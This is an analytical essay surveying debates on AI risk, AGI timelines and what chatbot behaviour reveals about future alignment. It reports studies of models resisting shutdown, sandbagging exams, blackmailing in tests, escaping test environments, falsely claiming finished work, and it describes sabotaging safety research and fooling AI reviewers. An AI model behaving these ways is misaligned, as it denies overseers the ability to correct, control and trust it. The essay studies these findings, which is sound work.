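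Smith fears an AI that is like a genie, very capable and obedient, with no stable goals of its own. It need not be AGI, and it is dangerous because it does what an angry person tells it. So he no longer thinks an AI short of AGI must be harmless, but he has not accepted Yudkowsky's argument about machines with goals of their own.

### Weak systems with too much access

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, had separated these dangers in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in the same month as Smith's original essay. He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, but he signed the letter asking for a pause. He worried about what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and connections to other software. He thought that power often matters more than intelligence and often comes down to access, writing that "a single idiot with the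 nuclear codes could destroy the world."

Marcus's example in 2023 was a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate any piece of software. Today's agents do this, and an incident from the summer of 2026 shows how it can go wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who does not believe in superintelligence, describes hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents from an OpenAI experiment. He says OpenAI had removed restrictions from the agents and failed to contain them properly because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but no catastrophe.

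LLMs are not necessarily safe just because they are not AGI, but the danger Marcus describes is smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. For a mediocre system to cause a catastrophe, people must either connect it to something that could already cause one or use it against other people. They can also disconnect it afterwards, since it can't outwit them. Marcus wrote that in the worst cases many people could die, though perhaps not everyone. If LLMs stay below human level, they are unlikely to take control from us permanently, but misuse and accidents remain possible. Marcus also saw LLMs as a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be harder to control, and he thought it pointless to argue over which of these risks deserved concern.

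### Does "not AGI" mean "not soon"?

Newport's main argument is about the later systems. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport answered that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He wrote that if it is possible, we are "many, many key technical innovations away", and making LLMs bigger will not be nearly enough. The companies reply that AI will find the missing innovations by improving itself. Newport thinks this is an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without explaining how anything would work.

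Newport is right to ask people who forecast superintelligence by a certain year to explain how it will come about. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines a scientist who is convinced that we will soon bring back the dinosaurs. Colleagues would ask how, and they would laugh if the only answer was that genetics is moving fast.

But Newport's own forecast has the same problem. If nobody knows how to build the machine, nobody can count the missing innovations, so "many, many" is also a guess. He does not name them, which makes it hard to tell when one has arrived. One candidate is the ability to cope with an unfamiliar situation. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. As one of Newport's readers pointed out, the best models could not get past 2% early in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's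 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The games are far more orderly than a laboratory or a company, but if this ability was one of the missing innovations, it took less than a year to arrive.

AI self-improvement is an idea from the 1960s, and METR has now measured a modest version of it, finding that AI probably explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. This finding doesn't show that self-improvement leads to superintelligence.

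Newport also points out that AI includes much more than LLMs, and that the systems that predict how proteins fold, drive cars and win at games have little to do with LLMs. He uses this to argue that governments could slow down OpenAI and Anthropic without stopping progress. It is also a reason to doubt that AI as a whole has the same limits as LLMs.

The blogger Scott Alexander takes on the same argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026. He is willing to suppose that LLMs can never become AGI and that AGI needs a new paradigm. He denies that this puts it in the distant future, and he starts from a list of the discoveries that led to today's models:

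| Discovery | Date | Years since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | |
| Multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers | 1967 | about 10 to 15 |
| Modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers | 2010 | 43 |
| Transformer and LLM | 2017 | 7 |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 5 |
| Chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps | 2024 | 2 |

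How long we should expect to wait for AGI depends on how much of today's AI technology it can reuse. Alexander thinks it will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Sceptics such as Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun usually say the field went wrong with LLMs. If they are right, the missing discovery may be about as big as the transformer, or at worst as big as deep learning.

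To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we have no grounds to think we are near the start or the end of the interval between two discoveries. If today is a random moment in that interval, and the last discovery came *t* years ago, then

chance of waiting more than *r* further years = *t* / (*t* + *r*)

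The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of waiting more than three further years for something equally important is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that it arrives by 2029. The same calculation gives a 25% chance of a discovery as big as deep learning within about five years. Alexander observes that people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will happen at roughly that time. So even someone who is certain that LLMs are a dead end can't rule out AGI by the early 2030s.

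### Do past gaps limit the next one?

Alexander calls Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound", meaning that the true wait is probably shorter. It cannot be an upper bound in the ordinary sense, as the formula shows when we carry it further than he does:

| Chance that the discovery has arrived | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2042 |
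| 75% | 2053 | 2074 |
| 90% | 2107 | 2170 |

A person who accepts the 25% chance of a breakthrough by 2029 should, by the same rule, accept a 25% chance that none will come before 2053. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given even odds of the next big discovery by 1987. By the dates in Alexander's list, it came in 2010. A wait that long had a 23% chance, so the delay is consistent with the rule, but anyone who had treated 1987 as the latest possible date would have been wrong by 23 years.

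The gaps also depend on who writes the list. Alexander leaves out backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with many layers, which became widely known in 1986. Including it splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. The list also contains only successes, chosen in hindsight. In 1977 nobody could have said which of the ideas circulating then belonged on it.

If Newport is right that AGI needs many innovations, the odds of it arriving soon fall quickly. Suppose it needs two discoveries as big as the transformer, and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years. The chance of getting both is about 6%, and lower if researchers need the first before they can look for the second. This is the best defence of Newport's position, but it works only if the innovations are large and numerous, and he has not shown that they are.

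Alexander has two good reasons to expect a shorter wait than the rule suggests. The field has far more researchers than it used to, and AI now does some of the work, which may make up for the easy discoveries having already been made. And although it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He is less convincing when he predicts that, if LLMs stall, there will be only "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try out ideas they already have, because this assumes one of those ideas will work.

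Others besides the laboratories are looking for alternatives to LLMs. Sarah Constantin used to believe that current methods lacked the "special sauce" of human intelligence and that nobody would fund a different approach. She withdrew both claims in *Rethinking AI*. Investors had put $675 million into one robotics company, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on learning from rewards, had co-founded a company to build AGI. Money does not guarantee a discovery, but it means a good alternative will probably be tested.

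Alexander's argument thus shows that we can't be confident AGI is decades away, but not that it will come soon, and his own forecasts fit this. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

### A danger from a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, agrees with Newport that LLMs will never become superintelligent, but he is far more alarmed than most people who think they will. In 2025 Byrnes argued that brains have a fairly simple method of learning that LLMs lack. The brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which is small. Evolution produced that design on the African savannah, and people with the same design of brain later invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually work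 out how brains do this.

Byrnes thinks that once the new method produced anything impressive, progress to superintelligence would be very fast. It might take no more than 30 person-years of further research, and not much computing power. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that starts from LLMs, puts the same step at millions of person-years. If he is right, the products on sale shortly before the breakthrough would give the public almost no warning.

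The brain proves that intelligence of this kind is possible without an LLM, but we can't infer from that when anyone will copy it. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works and that their simulations are toys. His figure of 30 person-years is a guess.

Other researchers replied that a new method would first appear in a weak and expensive form, and that companies would combine it with LLMs, so progress would be more gradual. LLMs also have a simple core, which one critic thought would fit into a 30-page guide, yet they still took years of work. Chess and Go programs also took many years to go from the level of ordinary human players to surpassing the best. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would do nothing that LLMs can't already do until it was nearly finished, so nobody would notice the weak versions. The historical examples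 favor the critics, but even they consider his scenario unlikely rather than impossible.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to be more inclined to scheme and deceive than LLMs are. If he is right, a halt in chatbot progress would be a poor reason to relax, and researchers could not assume that whatever makes an LLM behave well would also work on brain-like AI.

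## Does a well-behaved chatbot show that future systems will be safe?

Byrnes's warning is about brain-like AI, but the good behaviour of today's language models might not carry over to more capable language models either. Most people know AI as a chatbot that answers politely, refuses to help build a bomb and apologises when corrected. If future systems will be like that but cleverer, there seems to be reason to doubt premise 4 of the argument for danger, which says that people will find it hard to give machines the right goals. Some researchers think today's good behaviour is almost no evidence about how hard this will be, and others think it nearly settles the question.

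### Ruthenis and the limits that keep chatbots safe

In 2023 the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued that current AIs provide almost no data about how hard it will be to align AGI. The fear of AGI is based on what people can do. They can plan in secret, deceive one another and pursue a goal while others try to stop them. Some people are much better at this than others, and a machine might be better than any of them. Optimists had replied that nobody could find anything like this inside an LLM. Ruthenis agreed, but thought they were wrong to apply this to AGI. A system that cannot plan carefully in private is harmless, but that same limit keeps it from doing the most difficult things that people do. Companies want systems that can do those things, so they are trying to remove the limits that make their products safe.

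Ruthenis imagined a researcher who correctly concludes that today's models are harmless and stops thinking about it. That conclusion depends on the models being bad at planning. Later the researcher finds a small design change that makes models much better at planning, but nobody rechecks the conclusion because everyone still thinks of the new system as an LLM with a tweak.

Critics granted that an ordinary chatbot's good behaviour is little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. But they objected that an LLM agent might take over most human research while doing all its planning in written steps that people can read, and so be very capable without plotting in private. They added that carefully designed experiments on current models, such as training one to misbehave and studying how it does so, could give useful data about alignment. Ruthenis admitted that wanting a catchy title might have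 led to some overstatement, and that current models do provide some evidence about how training shapes behaviour, but mostly stood by the claim.

Ruthenis's argument has since become harder to apply. Ruthenis expected that LLMs trained as they were in 2023 would never do anything as interesting as inventing a new field of science. The model behind Fable and Mythos has not founded a field, but it has solved open problems in physics. Developers have also added training on problems with checkable answers. So either something other than their limits kept LLMs safe, or developers have begun to remove those limits. Ruthenis doesn't explain how to tell which is true.

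### What a polite chatbot is worth

Suppose that today's chatbots are 95% likely to behave well if future systems will be safe, and 80% likely to behave well if future systems will be unsafe. The second figure is high because companies train chatbots to be pleasant, and would fix or withdraw an unpleasant one, whether or not later systems will be safe. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.19, so good behaviour should raise someone's estimate that future systems will be safe from 50% to about 54%.

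That is a small change, and millions more pleasant conversations would add little to it, because whatever makes a chatbot polite to one customer makes it polite to the next. Yet some people have changed their minds a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He is hopeful about using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, particularly because current models are better aligned than he had expected. Going from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of those ranges, takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12, equivalent to about 14 independent observations as strong as the one in the example. Dalrymple must therefore have better evidence than politeness, or think that dangerous systems would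 have shown signs of danger by now much more often than the 80% allows.

### The hard parts have not arrived

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current LLMs "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, would want on careful reflection over what an average person would want. He is still very worried because he thinks current models have not yet tested the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard.

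One of those reasons is that people can correct a model and try again only as long as they can read what it did and see that it was wrong. They lose this ability when the work becomes too complicated for them to judge. In November 2025 Hubinger thought this had not happened, and that people sometimes needed help reviewing the work only because there was so much to read. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees, writing in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. Once they are, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

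The other reason is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly in a situation its developers could not check. Researchers have already caught models doing this, but Hubinger points out that those models were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasons while working out their answers. He thinks theatrical misbehaviour such as blackmail comes from models imitating the AIs in fiction. A more capable model might instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would act, and hide what it was doing much better.

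In early 2024 Hubinger gave a probability of catastrophe for each of three ways in which training could produce a model with bad goals. His essay returns to them:

| How the bad goals could arise | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | What had happened by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From learning to predict text | 5–10% | Much larger models showed no sign of it, and he lowered the figure to 1–5% |
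| From later training that brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | It had happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| From rewarding success at long tasks in the real world, such as running a company | 20–25% | Developers had done too little of this training to find out |

These numbers are one person's judgement, but they illustrate a sensible way to learn from well-behaved models. Hubinger became less worried about the danger that present models' behaviour had really tested, but not about long tasks, because a model that has never had to run a company has not shown what it would do to stay in charge. Training that rewards an AI chief executive for success would also reward the habits that instrumental convergence predicts, such as gathering money and influence. Hubinger thought companies were clearly moving towards such training.

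### Alignment by default

Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks the methods developers already have will be enough. According to Transformer, he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He is optimistic because LLMs picked up an understanding of human values from human writing. As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever acquire such an understanding, since the most impressive systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing against itself. Garriga-Alonso thinks further training only has to bring out what LLMs have already learned about human values.

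Like Barnett and colleagues, he expects developers to have many chances to notice and correct failures. He thinks new models are too expensive, and progress too smooth, for any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A model that people trust can also help supervise the next one, which will be only slightly more capable.

Some good evidence supports his view. At Anthropic, one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as one where it could prevent its imminent shutdown by harming people, and another AI judges its behaviour. Leike writes that the results of heavier reward-based training made him nervous in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then all improved over about six months, even though the companies were still increasing this kind of training. *The state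 of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also finds that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. These findings count against the prediction that more reward-based training would steadily make models worse.

Hubinger answered Garriga-Alonso that a model can be dangerous without being able to take over the world. Companies will use their models to design the next ones, and a model with bad goals could sabotage safety research and pass those goals on to a more capable successor. Garriga-Alonso replied that people would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of its predecessor. But sabotage might be as simple as reversing a plus or minus sign in an experiment, which would leave little trace in the model's written reasoning.

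The plan to have models supervise models also has a more ordinary problem, which is that current models may not be well behaved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, disputes that they are in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects to do alone. They often stopped early and claimed to have finished, and on the hardest tasks they commonly cheated without making it clear. Greenblatt would call a human colleague who acted like this "pathologically dishonest". When he had other copies of the AI review the work, the write-ups sometimes fooled them, occasionally even after he had told them exactly what sort of cheating to look for.

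He thinks the models behave this way because training rewarded them for seeming to succeed, not because they have a secret plan. His account rests mostly on his own experience with two models, which newer ones have since replaced, and he gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. He expects it to last longest on work that even experts find hard to check, and much alignment research is like that. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails would never see this problem, so their good impression of it is weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody can easily check the result.

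### Human-like goals can still be dangerous

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein agree with the optimists that LLMs don't fit the classic picture. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), they explain that the classic argument treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which leave room for humans. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that must make exactly a million paperclips and turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. LLMs learned by imitating people, so their goals are not random, and it is hard to picture Claude doing this.

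Salib and Goldstein see two remaining dangers. The first is that more trial-and-error training could pull a model's goals away from human ones. Reasoning models learn partly in this way, as game-playing programs do, and those programs often find strategies that no person would think of. The second is that even human-like goals are dangerous, since people have them and still rob one another and fight wars. AIs and people might compete for scarce resources, and each side might attack because it expected the other to. To make cooperation more attractive, Salib and Goldstein would let sufficiently capable AIs own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits.

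If they are right, even a perfect test of a chatbot's character would not be enough, because decent people also fight when they feel threatened. But two sides compete for resources only if both want them. Today's chatbots show little sign of wanting anything for themselves after a conversation ends, so this danger, too, depends on how companies train agents to pursue long-term goals.

### What would make good behaviour stronger evidence?

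Good behaviour is weak evidence because an unsafe system could easily produce it. A useful test is one that unsafe systems usually fail. Researchers can measure how good a test is by deliberately giving some models bad goals (such models are called model organisms) and asking people who don't know which models these are to find them. If they find 80% of them, a model with bad goals has about a 20% chance of passing. If a safe model has a 95% chance, it is 4.75 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 83%, instead of to 54%. This works only if bad goals that arise by accident are about as easy to find as planted ones. The result also applies only to the model tested, so researchers would have to repeat the exercise as models became more capable.

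The test should also be hard for the model to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to build such a test. The institute gave four models from 2025 the role of research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged some cases, but people who checked a sample found only false alarms, and the institute confirmed no sabotage. On everyday programming tasks, no model could tell the simulation from real use more than 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

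The sabotage scenarios were less convincing. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might commit sabotage only when very confident that nobody would catch it. Their result is much better evidence than a pleasant chat, but nobody knows how often a model with bad goals would have passed.

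Hubinger therefore wants researchers to look inside models as well. A more capable model can be better at behaving well in a test, but it isn't clear that it can also be better at not thinking about the test. Reading those thoughts reliably would help researchers a great deal, but so far they have had trouble telling one motive from another.

### Does bad behaviour in tests count?

In a well-known 2025 test, a model playing a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and used this to blackmail the employee. Other models have deliberately done badly on exams after reading that a high score would stop their developers from releasing them. People who discount good behaviour as evidence of safety often treat results like these as early signs of disaster.

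*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many scientists believed that people would soon converse with animals. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest utterance was a string of 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

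Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers prompt their subjects too. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to reach its goal. In another famous case, a researcher suggested the website TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and did the browsing. GPT-4 is said to have hired a worker there and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues propose checking such experiments by keeping their structure but making the story harmless. For example, a model that must recommend one dessert might read that another is better and waver between them. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, yet wavering between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown may be the same behaviour. They still take the danger seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

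The shutdown tests show why such checks matter. Palisade Research found that some models, while working through a set of maths problems, interfered with a script that was about to turn them off. It linked this to old predictions that machines would resist being turned off. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reported that the models seemed to be trying to finish their work. When his team told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting. Trying to finish a task is much less frightening than a will to survive, but it can't be the full explanation, since Palisade's models sometimes resisted even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

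Models may misbehave because they think researchers want them to. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models that they were dealing with real users. The models still judged 15% to 55% of the interactions to be tests, and were more suspicious when the text was in the technical style of an AI researcher. A scheming model that suspects a test should behave well, so Baek and colleagues suggest that some models that misbehave are instead trying to give researchers an interesting result. They acknowledge that a clever schemer might not trust its own suspicions, and when they looked inside a model they could not separate the two motives. Their explanation is not entirely reassuring, because a model that misbehaves to please researchers might also behave well only for that reason.

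Bad behaviour can still be stronger evidence than good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* (If Anyone Builds It) that a kind AI and one with strange goals would both be helpful on an ordinary day. In the example above, bad behaviour has a 5% chance if future systems will be safe and a 20% chance if they will not. One case of it would lower the probability of safety from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than good behaviour makes.

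But those figures are for behaviour that nobody tried to provoke. In a scenario that researchers designed to bring out blackmail, the chance of seeing it might be 60% if future systems will be safe and 70% if they will not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.17, so seeing blackmail would raise a 50% chance of danger to about 54%. This evidence of danger would be about as weak as the evidence of safety from a polite chatbot.

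Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that lessons from LLMs will carry over to superintelligence. If they don't, the blackmail is no more evidence about superintelligence than good behaviour is. The two could reply that they are only showing that developers often fail to get the behaviour they intended. That is a fair use of the evidence, but then successes must count as well. According to Leike, some fairly simple extra training reduced blackmail and similar behaviour almost to zero in one family of tests. The models may have learned only to pass those tests, but anyone who says so is admitting that the tests were a poor guide to begin with. Similarly, optimists who call the blackmail play-acting need to explain why the politeness isn't play-acting too.

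Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes count evidence against their own view. Researchers found that a model they had trained to write flawed computer code also began to call itself a Nazi. This suggests that training a model to behave well in one way might also lead it to behave well in others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a small piece of good news.

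Bad behaviour is most useful as evidence when nobody tried to produce it. Greenblatt wanted his projects finished, and nothing in his instructions hinted that the models should oversell their work. The developers of the agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 had likewise meant to keep them in. Overselling a piece of work is much less frightening than blackmail, but it is better evidence that developers do not yet fully control what their models learn.

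## How much should a striking or disappointing product change what one expects?

People usually learn more from a new AI product about when advanced AI might arrive than about how it would behave. Evidence about timing can still be a reason to worry more or less, because the risk by a given date is the chance that advanced AI arrives by then multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose someone puts the first factor at 20% for 2040 and the second at 10%, which makes the overall risk 2%. A company then releases a product so good that this person raises the first figure to 50%, and the risk becomes 5%. A friend may correctly point out that the product is harmless, but that is no reason to go back to 2%.

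A jump from 20% to 50% takes a lot of evidence. The odds go from 1 to 4 to even, so the product must be four times as likely if advanced AI is coming by 2040 as if it is not. And anyone who would worry more on seeing such a product must worry less on not seeing it. If this person gave the product a 25% chance beforehand, the figures have to be these:

| | Advanced AI by 2040 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk |
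|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| The product is striking (25% chance) | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| The product is not striking (75% chance) | 10% | 10% | 1% |

A quarter of 5% plus three quarters of 1% is 2%, the figure the person started with. If the sum were higher, the person should have been more worried before the launch.

### Worry that rises on schedule

A person can even reasonably expect to become more worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passenger, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. If the passenger reaches that point and sees no sign, the risk rises to 10%. The passenger could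 have predicted this rise with 80% confidence. That is consistent with an initial risk of 8% because there was also a 20% chance that the risk would drop to zero.

But the risk rises by only two percentage points. A passenger who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has either noticed something else, such as a very loud roar, or got the earlier figure wrong. Carlsmith's general limit is that people should never think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that their estimate will grow tenfold, or more than a 1 in 2 chance that it will double. For example, if someone thinks there is a 20% chance that they will later put the risk at 10%, those cases alone contribute 2% to their current estimate, so it can't be 1%.

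Carlsmith broke this rule. In 2021 he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of less than 8% if such AI is built. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than a risk of that size would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He could have found the mistake by doing this division, without waiting for a new product.

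This doesn't mean anyone has to stand by a careless first guess. A person who dismissed the whole subject in 2021 without thinking about it hadn't made a real forecast, and in such cases Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate.

### What a launch can reveal

A product is evidence about the speed of progress if people compare it with earlier systems on the same tasks. It can also be evidence about how well companies control their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot briefly deceived, manipulated and threatened some of its users. Carlsmith did not think this was the most worrying kind of deception, but people learned that a large company would release a system whose behaviour it did not fully control.

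The third thing to watch is how rivals and investors respond. After ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "Code Red", and Microsoft's chief executive announced that the race had begun. A race can bring advanced AI closer and leave less time to make it safe, so it may raise both factors, even if the product that started it has limited abilities.

A launch is much less informative about how many discoveries still separate today's systems from advanced AI, or about what a far more capable system would do when nobody could check its work. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, lists "trusting surface model impressiveness" among common errors in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview. It is just as easy to underestimate a model because it seems unimpressive on the surface.

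### Why ChatGPT was a poor gauge

Companies choose launch dates partly for business reasons. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT with an older model, so people who judged the state of the art by what they could use were at least one generation behind.

Ease of use also changes how capable a system seems. In a 2023 essay in The Conversation, an AGI researcher argued that ChatGPT was more a product than a research breakthrough. GPT-3 had many of the same capabilities in 2020, but ordinary people could not easily access it. The researcher and many others wrote papers about what GPT-3 could and couldn't do, but little changed outside research.

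This is mostly right, though it makes the two systems sound more alike than they were. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that the original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions. OpenAI's work on that problem led to InstructGPT, which came out in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. The advance was real, but anyone following the field could have seen it before ChatGPT launched.

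Lovely also gives METR's estimates of each model's *time horizon*. This is the length of the programming tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the same tasks take a person:

| Model | Reached the public | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | November 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

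The horizon grew only fourfold in the two and a half years before ChatGPT, which astonished the public, but 27-fold in the 29 months before GPT-5, which most people found disappointing. Most people did not want ChatGPT for programming, so this measure misses some of what they liked about it. Still, public amazement was clearly a poor measure of this kind of progress.

Fluent speech distorts expectations further, because we tend to assume that a good talker has the rest of human intelligence too. A few months before ChatGPT came out, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* recounts that he compared it to an eight-year-old who happens to know physics. Carlsmith noticed a milder version of the effect in himself. He had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him had failed to imagine that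 people would talk to a smart machine. When one answered him in a human-sounding voice, he felt that something had changed. He describes this as his gut catching up with his head. He already had nearly all the information the voice gave him, but his gut had ignored it.

People can also feel too little concern. Carlsmith suspects that when a machine does something people once feared, it often seems harmless because the rest of life has not changed. Someone who still has the same apartment and the same bad back may conclude that this can't be what they were afraid of.

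How much people should have learned from ChatGPT therefore depends on what they already knew. Suppose a newcomer and an informed person both start with a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2040. The newcomer had given a chatbot this good a 25% chance, and can reasonably raise the 20% to 50%, as in the first table. The informed person had used GPT-3 and InstructGPT and was 90% sure that such a chatbot was coming. That person cannot go above 22%, because 90% of any higher figure is more than the original 20%. If the second factor stays at 10%, the newcomer's estimate of the overall risk rises from 2% to 5%, and the informed person's rises to 2.2% at most.

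Scott Alexander defends this sort of calm in Astral Codex Ten's *Against learning from dramatic events*. He imagines someone who can't decide between two theories about laboratory accidents. Under one, the chance that an accident causes a pandemic in any given decade is 33%, and under the other it is 10%, so this person's estimate is the average, about 21%. Learning that COVID came from a laboratory should raise the estimate for the next decade to about 27.5%, and learning that it didn't should lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% as well, so where COVID came from hardly matters for policy.

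Alexander allows exceptions, such as an event that reveals a flaw in someone's whole picture of how things work. ChatGPT was such an event for people who had assumed that computers would never handle ordinary language. Some insiders were surprised too. According to Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that he had recently changed his mind about how well these systems reason. Even someone who had predicted the chatbot perfectly could learn from its launch how many people wanted one, and therefore how much money would follow.

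### GPT-5 and the claim that progress had stalled

If a striking product is a poor gauge, a disappointing one should be too. GPT-5 was the most eagerly awaited AI release until then, and OpenAI tried hard to raise expectations. At the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that talking to GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 an expert with a PhD in any subject. He had already told a podcaster that GPT-5 made him feel useless.

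Within hours, users were posting examples of the new model's silly mistakes. On the betting site Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. OpenAI had also switched off its older models without warning, and more than 4,000 people signed a petition to get one of them back, as Newport reported in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the rollout (Lichtenberg, *‘It’s almost tragic’*, 2025).

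Many people concluded that the whole field had stalled. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

Marcus (2025) made the most substantial case for this conclusion in *GPT-5*. He accepted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". But while GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each seemed a radical advance on the model before, GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, a rival released the previous month, and did worse than it on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess, invented facts and muddled the parts of objects in pictures.

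Marcus thought these errors had a common cause. In 1998 he had shown that the neural networks of the time could not reliably extend a rule beyond the kind of examples they had learned from. A new study from Arizona State University found that the step-by-step reasoning of language models broke down in the same way. If this was a basic limit of the method, it would explain why several companies had together spent about half a trillion dollars and run into the same problems. Marcus used "hit a wall" to mean making progress on some things while staying stuck on others, so higher test scores alone would not refute him.

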